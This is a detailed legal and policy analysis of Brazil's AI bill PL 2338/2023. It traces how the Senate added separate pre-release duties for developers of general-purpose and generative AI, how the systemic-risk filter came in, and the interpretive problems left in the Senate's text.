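# General-purpose and generative AI in Brazil's AI bill: separate duties outside the high-risk list

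## The bill, its risk categories and the problem of models with many uses

Projeto de Lei (PL) 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill that would set general rules for artificial intelligence. How strict the rules are depends mainly on what people use an AI system for and in what setting, an approach known as use-based classification. This works well for a tool with one purpose. For example, a program that screens CVs falls under recruitment, which is on the bill's list of high-risk uses, so the firms that make and use the program can look up their duties.

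A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is harder to classify. The same model can screen CVs, write software and answer medical questions, and the company that trained it may not know which of these its customers plan to use it for. If strict duties apply only to listed uses, that company may have few duties until someone uses the model for one of them. But if the company is responsible for everything the model could conceivably do, nearly every such model is high-risk and the list no longer separates high-risk models from the rest. Brazil's Senate kept the list and added separate duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI.

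Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. It grew out of a year's work by a commission of jurists led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. (Both work at Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation that contributed to the drafting and campaigned for the bill.) The Senate passed a much-revised version on 10 December 2024, with four senators on record against it, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. Both dates are from the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. To become law, the bill needs the approval of the Chamber and the president, according to Stones Law's *Brazil Senate Advances Discussions on Bill to Regulate AI Use*.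 At the latest reports it was still in the Chamber. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 to await an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

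Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, the member who drafts the version on which colleagues vote. His opinion of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, contains a nearly final text. The committee accepted one more amendment two days later, and the full Senate adjusted the wording of Article 44, on a public database of high-risk AI. The earlier articles seem to have kept their numbering, since Articles 5, 6, 16 and 40 have the same numbers and substantially the same wording in the Chamber's version, as quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

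### Prohibited, high-risk and everything else

Article 13 bans developing, implementing or using AI for a handful of purposes that it classes as "excessive risk". One is exploiting people's vulnerabilities so that they act in ways that damage their health, safety or other rights. Another is universal scoring of citizens by the state, based on their social behaviour or personality, to decide illegitimately or disproportionately who gets public services. The article also bans live remote biometric identification in public places, with four exceptions, including the execution of arrest warrants. The civil-society coalition Direitos na Rede (2025) argues that an outright ban is justified because the possible benefits of these systems cannot outweigh the harm. It reads the article as allowing purposes to be added to the list but not removed.

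Most of these bans depend on a system's purpose, and a general model has no single purpose. The first paragraph of Article 13 partly covers this gap by obliging developers to take measures against the use of their systems for the banned ends. Zanatta and Rielli go further and read the article as forbidding the distribution of language models that imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They cite the death of a 14-year-old in the United States after compulsive use of a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Their reading is open to dispute because the relevant item begins with the words "with the purpose of", and a company selling companion chatbots would surely reply that its purpose was entertainment.

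High-risk uses are legal but come with conditions. Article 14 lists twelve purposes and contexts, among them:

- screening and evaluating candidates for a job;
- deciding who is eligible for public assistance or social security;
- helping with medical diagnoses and procedures, where there is a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity.

A system can be used in one of these fields and still fall outside the category. Article 14 excludes AI that serves as an intermediate technology without influencing the result, and AI that performs a narrow processing task. Software that only puts CVs into a common format before a recruiter reads them would probably be excluded, but software that ranks the CVs would not.

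Article 15 would also let regulators add new high-risk uses to the list, based on criteria such as the reversibility of the harm and the effect on vulnerable groups. Gomes argued that a closed list would keep the law from adapting and would give an unfair advantage to firms in unlisted sectors, which could run equally risky systems without the same duties. Industry worried about the discretion this gives regulators, and Gomes partly addressed this concern by requiring them to hear the affected economic sectors first. In another concession, Gomes removed the AI systems of internet applications from the list because the earlier wording was too generic and could affect freedom of expression.

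For high-risk systems, Article 18 requires both the firm that builds the system and the firm that uses it to test it, keep documentation and act against discriminatory bias where the system's application creates that risk. Article 25 also requires an algorithmic impact assessment, which covers the system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures that would prevent or reduce the harm. The firm must carry out the assessment before release and update it afterwards, and Article 28 makes the conclusions public, except for trade secrets.

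All other systems, a large group, carry few duties. Firms must still keep them secure, report serious incidents and attach an identifier to synthetic content, such as AI-made images or audio, so that others can check where it came from. Firms may also do a preliminary assessment, a simplified check of how risky their own system is. Article 12 makes this voluntary and treats it as good practice, which can count in a firm's favour if a regulator later considers penalties. Even if a firm skips it, the regulator can reclassify the system and order a full impact assessment after hearing the firm's defence.

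### What affected people could demand

Article 5 gives three rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk. People have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, except where the system serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. They also have a right to privacy and the protection of their personal data, and a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have discriminatory biases corrected.

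Article 6 adds rights only for people affected by high-risk AI. They can ask for an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, contest the result and request a review. They are also entitled to human review. Each of these rights has limits. Trade secrets can narrow the explanation, and the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

Pacheco's original bill gave people broader rights. In its English version, AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), anyone affected by an AI system has a right to an explanation, and a firm has fifteen days to provide it, with one possible extension. People could contest any decision with legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, whether or not the use was on a high-risk list. The Senate's version replaces the fifteen days with a "reasonable" period and limits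 all of these rights to uses on the list. A job applicant rejected by a ranking program could still demand an explanation, but someone who acts on bad advice from a general chatbot would have only the three rights in Article 5, unless the chatbot was being used for a listed purpose.

Additions to Article 5 would matter for general models partly because they would apply without any finding of high risk. Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to add a right to object to the use of one's personal data for training AI and a right not to be abusively manipulated by AI in ways that harm one's autonomy. It linked the second request to chatbots that flatter their users and imitate a human relationship.

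### The firms and the regulators

The bill divides the firms in the supply chain into three roles. Suppose a software company creates a CV-screening tool and sells it under its own brand. That company is the developer, and would still be if it had commissioned the code or gave the tool away. A reseller that supplies the tool to employers is the distributor. A supermarket chain that uses it to shortlist cashiers is the deployer (*aplicador* in Portuguese).

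Now suppose that the Recife company didn't train its own model and pays a large AI company for access to one. Each rejected job application then involves two developers. The AI company developed a general-purpose system, and the Recife company built a recruitment tool on top of it. Only the Recife company chose to use the model for recruitment, but the AI company knows far more about how the model was trained and where it tends to fail.

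Oversight would fall to the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, its Portuguese acronym). Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the system, issue general rules and regulate any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. Sectoral authorities would write and enforce the specific rules for their fields; Zanatta and Rielli name Anvisa for health products, Anatel for telecommunications, Anac for civil aviation and the Central Bank. The bill rules out any hierarchy between the ANPD and these authorities. The system would also include a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of experts and scientists.

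### General-purpose models, generative models and APIs

An AI model is a large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input into an output. The AI system is the whole product built around the model, including its interface, instructions and filters. Older AI products usually had a model trained for one task, such as spotting fraudulent card payments. Developers train a general-purpose model on a huge and varied body of data, so it learns patterns that apply to many tasks, including some that nobody planned. Other firms can then build it into their own products.

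A generative model produces new content or substantially alters existing content, whether text, images, sound, video or computer code. A model can be generative, general-purpose or both. The model behind a leading chatbot is both. A model that only composes background music is generative but has a narrow use. A model that converts documents into numerical codes for other programs to search, sort or compare is not generative, but it may serve dozens of purposes.

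Firms often reach such models through an application programming interface (API), a set of protocols and functions that lets one piece of software interact with another. When a recruiter at the supermarket chain uploads a CV, the Recife company's tool sends the text to the AI company's computers over the internet, with an instruction to compare it with the job description. The model runs there and returns an answer, which the tool turns into a score. The Recife company never holds a copy of the model, so it cannot examine the model's inner workings or the data used to train it. The AI company may not know that its answer to a request will stop an applicant from getting an interview. Assessing the risk properly requires information from both firms.

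### The separate track in outline

Articles 29 to 33 set out the duties for general-purpose and generative AI, in a separate section after the rules for high-risk systems. These duties fall on developers and start earlier than the bill's other rules, before anyone has put the model to a listed use.

Article 29 requires all developers covered by the section to carry out the preliminary assessment, which is voluntary for other AI systems. They must estimate the system's expected levels of risk, considering the uses they can reasonably foresee, and check for potential systemic risk, which broadly means the possibility of significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights.

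Where there is systemic risk, Article 30 adds a longer list of requirements for the developer to meet before commercial release. These include documenting tests and the risks that remain after development, publishing a summary of the training data, and writing instructions that downstream firms can understand. The requirements also apply to models offered free under an open-source licence.

Article 31 covers generative AI and does not mention systemic risk. It requires developers to take measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression and the integrity of information. Developers must also show regulators evidence of those measures if asked in a formal proceeding.

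Article 32 covers the relationship between the AI company and the Recife company. Developers that offer their models for use in other firms' services, through an API or similar means, must cooperate with those firms for as long as they provide and support the service, to reduce risks and respect people's rights. The duty covers only the developer's own part in the chain, a limit Gomes added in the December text. Article 33 lets the ANPD, together with the rest of the SIA, decide when developers may simplify or skip any of these obligations, depending on the risk and the state of the technology.

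## 2023 and 2024: from assessing intended uses to separate duties for models

The bill that Pacheco introduced in May 2023 did not define general-purpose AI and dealt with it in one sentence of Article 13. That sentence required providers (the bill's word for developers at the time) of general-purpose systems to include "the intended purposes or applications", in AGORA's English version, in their preliminary assessment and judge them against the list of high-risk uses. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 had five articles on general-purpose and generative AI. Most of their content was in place by July 2024, but the systemic-risk condition, which now limits the longest list of duties, was added only on 28 November, twelve days before the final vote.

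### What the 2023 bill would have caught and missed

The 2023 bill made the preliminary assessment compulsory for every AI system before release. The AI company whose model powers the Recife firm's recruitment tool would have had to treat the model as high-risk if it had named recruitment as one of the model's purposes. If it had described the model as a general writing assistant, the assessment would have contained no use on the high-risk list, and the company would have kept a record of the assessment and released the model.

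The 2023 rule would have covered the Recife firm either way, because the firm was also a provider and its product has only one purpose. The rule therefore worked reasonably well when somebody built a dedicated tool for a listed use. It did little about the company that trained the model, and it gave that company a reason to describe its purposes narrowly. The bill included penalties for fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful assessments, but a company that had never planned for its model to be used in recruitment could honestly leave that use out.

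The regulator could correct this later by reclassifying a system and ordering an algorithmic impact assessment, or by adding to the high-risk list. Some of the criteria for additions, such as large-scale use and low transparency, describe large language models well. But the list consisted of purposes, and it is unclear whether the regulator could have added a model regardless of how people used it.

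Some harms also fell outside the bill's list of high-risk uses. A faked video of an election candidate, for example, involves no recruitment, medical diagnosis or benefits decision. For such cases the 2023 text offered only the general governance duties that applied to all AI and a principle in Article 3 about preventing "systemic risks" from unintentional uses and unforeseen effects. The principle created no specific duty for general models. The June 2024 draft shortened it to "risks and damage", which removed the phrase "systemic risk" from the bill. The phrase was restored several months later with a definition and a different function.

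### June and July 2024: the new section

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, which took up Pacheco's bill together with nine others. Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, published a preliminary text for comment in April 2024 and his first formal report on 7 June. By then the chapter on governance had a separate section on general-purpose and generative AI.

The two halves of that section had different origins. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024) describes the rules on general-purpose systems only as an innovation to bring the bill closer to the international context. The European Union had just adopted its AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models, but *Parecer* does not name the Act as the source.

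The reasons for regulating generative AI were more concrete and more specific to Brazil. Gomes warned that synthetic images and video could defeat identity checks, damage people's reputations and mislead voters. Three of the other bills before the committee dealt with parts of this problem. One required consent for AI recreations of dead people, another restricted manipulated images in advertising, and the third raised the penalties for defamation and false identity when the offender used AI. The June text partly covered the same subject, and the rule on marking synthetic content came from an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso. This history probably explains why generative AI kept a separate article with its own list of risks.

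The June text also required developers of general-purpose systems to assess the uses they could "reasonably expect", whereas the 2023 bill had required them to assess the uses they intended. Under the new wording, the AI company had to assess recruitment if its customers would predictably use the model for it.

This closed the gap in the 2023 rule but risked covering too many models. The June and July texts required an algorithmic impact assessment whenever the preliminary assessment found a system to be high-risk. People can reasonably be expected to ask a leading chatbot about job applicants and medical symptoms, so on one reading nearly every such model would have needed the full assessment. On another reading few would have, because Article 14 then covered systems "developed and used" for the listed purposes, and developers do not build general chatbots specifically for recruitment. The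 drafts did not settle which reading was correct.

In a second report, on 18 June, Gomes accepted Amendments 15 and 16, both by Senator Alessandro Vieira. They added a definition of "API", which is in the text of 4 July but not in that of 7 June, and a duty to write technical documentation and instructions that firms further down the chain can understand. The July report extended the instructions to distributors and set a five-year period for which developers had to keep the documentation available to the regulator.

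The text of 4 July is the strictest of the versions from July onwards. Article 30 applied to every general-purpose system that a developer wanted to release commercially, regardless of risk. Articles 31 to 33 already covered the same subjects as in the Senate's final version. The bill exempted private, non-commercial use of AI and provided for simpler rules for open and free standards and formats, but neither provision applied to anything covered by this section of the bill.

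The drafting was still rough. Article 30 first required the developer to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, "including those relating to", followed by a blank space and a semicolon where a list of risks was evidently meant to go.

Senators Carlos Viana and Laércio Oliveira proposed changes to the requirements for developers of general-purpose AI in Amendments 58 and 89. Gomes rejected both in a paragraph that also covered six amendments on governance and impact assessments. His reasons concerned public participation in impact assessments and their publication, and he gave none specific to general-purpose AI.

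### 28 November: systemic risk becomes the filter

The committee held three more hearings at the start of July and another on 4 September. The next report came on 28 November and changed the section more than any other version after June. It added the definition of systemic risk to Article 4, and Gomes described the term as a "filter" for specific and additional obligations on general-purpose AI. Article 30 now applied only to systems with systemic risk. Its contents changed as well:

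| Subject | 4 July | 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | General-purpose | General-purpose and generative, with systemic risk |
| Description of the model | Not required | Required |
| Foreseeable risks | Show through tests that the developer has identified, reduced and mitigated them | Document the tests and analyses done to identify and manage them |
| Remaining risks | Document them, along with environmental and social impacts | Document them |
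| Qualities of the system | Appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility throughout its life | No requirement |
| Training data | Lawfully collected and properly governed | The same, plus a published summary |
| Afterwards | Keep technical documentation for five years | Developers may adopt a code of good practice to show compliance |

On balance, the changes benefited developers. The July text required them to show that they had reduced the risks. From November they instead had to document what they had tested, which a developer can do thoroughly and still release a risky model. The bill also dropped the requirement on interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, how well people can understand a system and correct it). That requirement would have been hard to meet, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. But it was also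 the only one in the section that concerned people's ability to keep control of the system itself.

The public gained access to the summary of training data. Article 30 also came to cover generative models, as Vieira had requested in Amendment 14. The November report's text already included this change, but the report did not list the amendment as accepted. Gomes corrected the record on 3 December, marking Amendment 14 as accepted and changing Amendments 15 and 16 from accepted to partly accepted.

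The November text replaced risks to the democratic process, in Article 31's list of risks to consider, with risks to freedom of expression and access to information. It kept risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. It also broadened Article 32 slightly, from models "offered as services" to models offered as a resource for building other firms' services, through an API or another form of integration.

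Other changes in the November text mattered almost as much. Article 14 now called a system high-risk if someone "employed" it for a listed purpose, without mentioning what it was developed for. A recruiter who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking would clearly fall within the new wording. The bill's exemption for private use no longer excluded general-purpose and generative AI, so people who use these systems privately and without an economic purpose would have no duties under the bill. The text also removed this exclusion from the provision that let regulators design simpler rules for open standards and formats. Article 30 still applied to models under free and open-source licences, so their developers kept a duty that regulators might later ease.

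Changes to the high-risk list also affected generative AI. In June and July, the list included the large-scale automated "production" of content by internet applications that aim to maximise the time people spend on them. A companion chatbot or an AI-generated image feed might have qualified. The November text removed "production" but kept recommendation and distribution, and the December text removed the whole item. After that, Article 31 was the bill's main remaining provision on risks from what generative models produce, apart from the bans and the rules on marking synthetic content.

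### Why the preliminary assessment stayed compulsory for these models

Until November, the bill required developers and deployers of all AI systems to do a preliminary assessment. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the requirement in Amendment 135. Gomes refused because he considered the procedure important for sorting systems by risk, but in the same report he made it voluntary for most systems.

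The report attributes this change to Senator Mara Gabrilli's Amendment 146, which it partly accepted. But Gomes summarised the amendment as mainly about health, and the only provision on the preliminary assessment he mentioned was a quicker way to accept analyses by foreign authorities. If his summary is complete, he gave industry considerably more than Gabrilli had requested. In December he described the change as a concession to economic freedom and cited it as a reason to reject four further amendments on assessments.

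The bill no longer required every system to be assessed, but assessment remained mandatory for general-purpose and generative AI. That duty moved from Article 12 to a new Article 29, in a section specific to these systems. In 2023, every system had needed an assessment, and general-purpose providers only had to add one item to theirs.

Neither report explains the difference, but the structure of the bill suggests a reason. A firm that sells recruitment software can find out whether its product is high-risk by checking the list in Article 14. The November text accordingly stopped tying the algorithmic impact assessment to the result of a preliminary assessment and required it whenever a system or its use is high-risk. The bill has no equivalent list for systemic risk, so somebody has to examine each model to find out whether Article 30 applies. If that examination were voluntary, a developer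 could avoid the longer list of duties by not carrying it out.

Moving the sentence on reasonably expected uses from Article 12 to Article 29 made its cross-reference wrong. In Article 12, it correctly referred to the criteria in "Section III of this Chapter – High Risk", but Article 29 is in the next chapter, where Section III is about the public sector. The December text changed the reference to Section I, which is also wrong because it contains general provisions. The words "High Risk" make the intention clear enough that a court would probably read the sentence as referring to Article 14 and the articles around it. But the sentence defines what developers must look for, so the error could still lead to disputes.

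### The attempt to limit the duties to high-risk systems

Four amendments submitted after the November report would have undone most of the separate track by limiting the section's duties to systems categorised as high-risk. Mecias de Jesus wrote Amendments 163 and 164, Izalci Lucas wrote 184 and Laércio Oliveira wrote 198.

The result would have been close to the 2023 position. The AI company would have had no duties under the section for a general model until it counted as high-risk, which after November depended on someone using it for a listed purpose. The section would not have covered a model that produced convincing fake videos but was not used for a listed purpose.

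Gomes rejected all four on 3 December, saying the text already made clear that the duties apply to general-purpose and generative systems "with systemic risk". That is true of Article 30, but Articles 29, 31 and 32 apply whether or not there is systemic risk.

Article 31 is the biggest problem for the rapporteur's argument. It lacks the condition in Article 30 but is in one respect more demanding, because it requires developers to mitigate risks, while Article 30 mostly requires documentation. A small Brazilian company that sells a model for composing jingles would have to comply with Article 31 unless the regulator exempted it under Article 33.

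The report of 3 December also does not address the real disagreement, which was whether a model should carry duties before anyone puts it to a listed use. The four amendments called for duties to depend on high-risk classification. Replying that the duties depend on systemic risk only answers a complaint about how many developers the section covers.

Senator Marcos Rogério went further in Amendment 153, which would have deleted Article 31 and removed internet applications from the high-risk list. Gomes agreed to the second change but kept Article 31 without discussing it separately. In the same report, he refused to delete the integrity of information from the criteria for adding high-risk uses, defending it as an established concept used by the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20.

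### Regulating uses or regulating developers

Gomes thanked organisations with very different interests for contributing to the June text. They included the Brazilian technology industry group Brasscom, the US-based Information Technology Industry Council, the banking federation Febraban, the consumer group Idec, the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana and the Direitos na Rede coalition. The amendments and the rapporteur's replies show where the choice between regulating uses and regulating developers became contentious in the committee.

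#### The case for regulating only uses

The argument starts from the fact that the same technology can be harmless or dangerous depending on the task. The June report lists text recognition, spelling correction, antivirus software, spam filters and computer opponents in video games as AI that needs no special rules. But the same language model can correct spelling and rank job applicants. A duty on the model makes spelling correction more expensive in order to address the risk in ranking applicants. Regulating the ranking addresses that risk directly, without adding duties to spelling correction.

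Gomes accepted much of this in November. He wrote that the bill's primary object was the use and application of AI systems, and that the new text regulated much less in advance and more after the fact. He contrasted it with Europe's precautionary approach and cited the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for the criticism that such rules are disproportionate and static. His description is hard to reconcile with Articles 29 to 31, which impose duties before release. Senators who wanted to limit the section to high-risk systems could fairly argue that their proposal followed the rapporteur's own principle.

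Another part of the argument is that the Recife firm knows what its tool is for, while the AI company may not. Senator Carlos Portinho proposed in Amendment 116 matching each firm's duties to its position in the chain and the stage of the system's life. Gomes rejected the amendment in July, but by November the article on high-risk systems had separate lists of duties for developers and deployers.

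Vague standards are another problem. In Amendment 154, which concerned the reporting of serious incidents, Rogério argued that references to the integrity of information and the democratic process would create ambiguity and invite excessive interpretation. The objection applies more strongly to Article 31. A developer can test whether a CV tool rejects women more often than men, but it is much less clear how to test whether a chatbot respects the integrity of information. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

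Amendment 104, by Izalci Lucas, removed large-scale implementation from the criteria for new high-risk uses. Gomes accepted it in November, arguing that the criterion could impose heavy burdens because most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. But the July text defined scale by the number of people affected, the geographical extent, and the duration and frequency of use, so the volume of training data was irrelevant. The committee thus gave up a way to account for very widely used systems.

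#### The case for duties on developers

The strongest reason for placing duties on developers is that a list of high-risk uses works only if the law can reach the user. The November changes made this reason stronger. For example, a person might use an image generator to make a humiliating fake picture of a neighbour, unpaid and on their own account. That use falls outside the high-risk list, which covers areas such as recruitment and health. If it also counts as private and non-economic, the bill imposes no duty on that person, although other laws may. The developer is then the only party with any responsibility under the bill for preventing the harm.

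The risks that Gomes described in June were mostly of this type. People who use a cloned face for fraud or spread a fake recording before an election will not do an impact assessment first. A developer can filter requests, test how easily people get around the filters and mark the output. These measures are imperfect, but they apply before the harm occurs and cover all users of the service.

Developers also have information that other firms need. Suppose the model misreads career breaks, which are more common in women's CVs. The Recife firm might notice this if it tests its tool well, but it could not correct the model. Vieira's amendments on documentation and the rule on cooperation through APIs responded to this dependence. These modest duties make use-based regulation work better, because a deployer cannot assess a tool properly without knowing the weaknesses of the model inside it.

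The bill also cannot rely on the people who use an AI system's results to catch every error. Amendment 130 would have taken AI used in the administration of justice off the high-risk list if a human supervised it. Gomes rejected it on the grounds that supervision does not necessarily lower the risk, because people may trust the system's results too much to question them. The same could happen to a recruiter who receives a neat ranking of two hundred applicants.

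These arguments support some parts of the section better than others. For recruitment and other listed uses, the developer mainly needs to supply information and help when something goes wrong, and a short duty to cooperate could cover most of that. The high-risk list does almost nothing about fake images, fraud and similar harms, so there is a good case for a duty to mitigate risks before release. The four amendments would have removed that duty where the list provides no substitute. But Article 31 goes further than this case requires, because it applies to every commercial generative model, however limited its abilities. A condition based on the harm a model could plausibly cause would have fitted the argument better, but the Senate put its risk condition in Article 30.

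Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed rules on "interactive AI" in Amendment 149. Gomes left them out, calling the subject important but too complex and fast-moving to settle then, and recommended further study and hearings. Trad instead obtained Article 78, under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needs updating.

### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The text of 3 December made few changes to the section. It corrected the numbering in Article 30 and added the limit on the duty to cooperate in Article 32. The committee approved the bill on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. The floor change to Article 44 did not affect the duties for general-purpose and generative AI.

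## The Senate text: which models are covered and when their risk is systemic

Three definitions in Article 4 determine which developers have duties under Articles 29 to 33. Item III defines a general-purpose AI system, and item IV defines generative AI as a model. Under item XXX, a risk is systemic if "a general-purpose and generative AI system" could have adverse effects that significantly affect people's fundamental rights, both individual and social. These definitions are inconsistent, and it is unclear whether those articles fully cover some common kinds of AI, such as image generators.

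### Systems, models and the word "and"

Under item III, a general-purpose system is based on a model trained on large-scale data. It can do a wide variety of distinct tasks and serve different purposes, including some it was not specifically developed for, and other firms can build it into their own products. The bill gives no figure for "large-scale" and no minimum number of tasks. Item IV covers any model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code.

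The difference between a system and a model matters because a product can have a much narrower use than the model inside it. The Recife firm's recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model but only compares CVs with job descriptions, so the tool itself is not a general-purpose system. If the firm also sold an office assistant under its own brand that answered whatever employees typed, the assistant would meet the definition in item III. The firm would then be the developer of a general-purpose system, even if it had never trained a model. Brazil's definition combines models and systems, while the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines them separately and places its main duties for general-purpose AI on the companies that provide the models.

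A company that publishes only a trained model could argue that it has not released a system. That argument fails against Article 30, whose requirements apply even if the developer supplies the system as a standalone model. Article 29 has no such provision, but a court would have little reason to excuse a developer from the required assessment, which determines whether Article 30 applies.

The phrase "general-purpose and generative" is a bigger problem. It could mean systems that are both at once, or it could cover two groups, general-purpose systems and generative ones. The two meanings give different results for an image generator that does nothing else, and for a large model that converts documents into numerical codes for search and sorting:

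| Type of model | If it must be both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind a leading chatbot | Articles 29, 31 and 32, plus 30 if the risk is systemic | The same |
| Image generator | Article 31 only | Articles 29, 31 and 32, plus 30 if the risk is systemic |
| Document-coding model | None of these articles | Articles 29 and 32, plus 30 if the risk is systemic |

(Article 32 applies only if other firms build services on the model.)

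If a system must be both general-purpose and generative to pose systemic risk under the bill, an image generator could never qualify, even if people used it to flood an election with fake photographs. Its developer would have to mitigate foreseeable risks under Article 31 but not do the preliminary assessment. The developer might also be unsure whether the product is general-purpose, since making advertisements, retouching photographs and drawing floor plans could count as distinct tasks or as the single task of making images.

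The wording of item XXX favours the narrow meaning, because it refers to a single system with both qualities. DataGuidance, a service that tracks regulation, translated it that way in its summary of the November text, as "a general-purpose, generative AI system". But its summary of the December text describes the systems that need a compulsory assessment as "generative and general-purpose AI systems", which sounds more like two groups. Stones Law also treats them as two categories.

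The bill's history supports the wider meaning more strongly. Gomes explained that Amendment 14 extended Article 30, which had covered general-purpose systems, to generative systems "also". If a system had to be both general-purpose and generative, the amendment would have removed non-generative systems from Article 30 and added nothing. Article 31 also applies to generative AI alone, which suggests the Senate saw it as a separate category. A court would therefore probably accept that either quality is enough, but the Chamber could settle this by changing "and" to "or".

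### The Article 29 assessment

Article 29 places duties on developers, not on distributors or deployers. But a deployer that sells its own general-purpose product may also be a developer, like the Recife firm with its office assistant.

The article does not specify when the assessment must happen, but Article 4 defines a preliminary assessment as one done before a system is used or released on the market. Release includes making the system available free of charge, so a free public preview would count. The bill does not cover research, development and testing before release, except for tests in real conditions. A company could therefore train a very capable model and study it in the laboratory without doing an assessment.

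Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) uses this exemption to argue that compulsory assessments would not hinder innovation. It asks the Chamber to require assessments for every AI system, with simpler versions or waivers for small firms and startups. Developers of general-purpose AI would still have more to do than other firms, because only Article 29 requires developers to look for systemic risk and consider uses they did not plan.

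The developer must first work out which uses it can reasonably expect. The bill does not list the evidence that counts, but a company's advertising, its customers' products and published surveys of how people use chatbots would all be relevant. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment would help the AI company only if it had good reason to believe that customers would comply. Article 12 lets firms ask others in the chain for the information they need for an assessment, subject to trade secrets. The AI company could ask the Recife firm what its tool does, but it could not get such information about future customers.

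Next, the developer compares the expected uses with the bill's provisions on high risk: Article 14, which lists the high-risk uses, and Article 15, which sets the criteria for adding more. Article 29 of the committee's December text contained a faulty cross-reference to these criteria, which may since have been corrected. Senado Federal records that the Senate attached a revised text on 19 December, and the version in the Chamber corrects small errors elsewhere, such as a stray "and" in Article 12. The official record mentions no correction to Article 29.

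The comparison does not expressly include the banned uses in Article 13, although developers must take measures against them. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that most of these bans apply only to systems made "with the purpose of" causing the harm. On its reading, the bill would allow a tool that can produce sexual abuse material involving children if its maker had some other purpose. Many image generators would fit that description, so an assessment that considered only the high-risk list could miss one of the worst uses people can reasonably be expected to attempt.

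Finally, the developer must identify the system's expected levels of risk, "including potential systemic risk". The plural "levels" matters because a system can be high-risk, pose systemic risk, or both, or neither. Article 29 does not require developers to repeat the assessment at fixed intervals, whereas Article 26 requires periodic updates of algorithmic impact assessments. A new system needs a new assessment, but the bill does not define when an update to a model makes it a new system. The ANPD would need to clarify this because AI companies often update a model several times under the same name.

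### Can a general model be high-risk?

Developers must compare a general-purpose system's expected uses with the high-risk list, and they may find that the system is high-risk. The rules for general models are therefore only partly separate from the list.

Recruitment is the use most likely to produce this result. Article 14's item on screening job candidates has no condition of its own, and the developer of a leading chatbot can hardly deny that it expects recruiters to use the product. The article attaches conditions to several other uses, including medical diagnosis. AI that selects students, for example, counts as high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the decision.

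The consequences of such a finding are less clear. Under Article 14, a system is high-risk when it is "employed" for a listed purpose. Taken literally, this makes the assessment only a forecast, and the chatbot becomes high-risk when a recruiter uses it to rank applicants. But Article 25 requires an impact assessment before release whenever "the system or its use" is high-risk. The maker of a CV-screening tool can comply only if the tool counts as high-risk before the first employer uses it. Article 14 does not limit this reasoning to single-purpose tools, so it could also apply to the chatbot.

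The literal reading is still more plausible for general models, because the alternative would make nearly every leading chatbot high-risk from the day of its release. That would bring back the over-inclusion that the separate section could have solved. Sectoral authorities could limit this effect by specifying which cases within the fields in Article 14 are high-risk, and a developer could petition them, using its preliminary assessment, to confirm that its system is not. Article 33 would not help, because it lets the ANPD ease only the duties in the section on general-purpose and generative AI.

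Regulators might also try to cover a model directly under Article 15. Some of its criteria for expanding the high-risk list describe the system itself, including how hard it is to explain or audit. Another is "systemic" potential for harm, with cybersecurity and violence against vulnerable groups as examples. The ANPD might want to use these criteria to add the most capable language models to the list by name.

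The rest of the wording makes that difficult. Article 15 lets regulators identify new high-risk "applications", and Article 16 uses the same word for the procedure. In his December opinion, Gomes described the list as one of applications and uses in context. Regulators could probably add "emotional support for children" as a use, but they could not add a particular model regardless of its use. They might come close by defining a use very broadly, such as open-ended conversation with the public. To do so, they would have to hold a public consultation, analyse the regulatory impact, hear the affected industries and provide a transition period. A company could also challenge such a broad category in court, arguing that it effectively lists models.

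### What makes a risk systemic

The definition of systemic risk leaves most of the difficult judgements to whoever applies it. The Chamber's version still used the committee's wording in September 2025, when Data Privacy Brasil proposed several new definitions about data but no change to this one.

The effects need only be potential, but the bill does not specify whether to judge that potential before or after safeguards. A chatbot that would readily help with fraud may refuse nearly all such requests once its developer adds filters. If the filters count, a careful developer could conclude that its model poses no systemic risk and that Article 30 does not apply. The structure of Article 30 suggests that they should not count, because it requires developers to document the risks that remain after development, which makes most sense if the classification comes first.

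The bill also does not specify a baseline for judging a model's harm. If free models can already write convincing scam messages, a new model with the same ability may add little harm. Its developer could argue that the effects do not "arise from" this system. A regulator could answer that this argument would let every developer avoid responsibility by pointing to the others.

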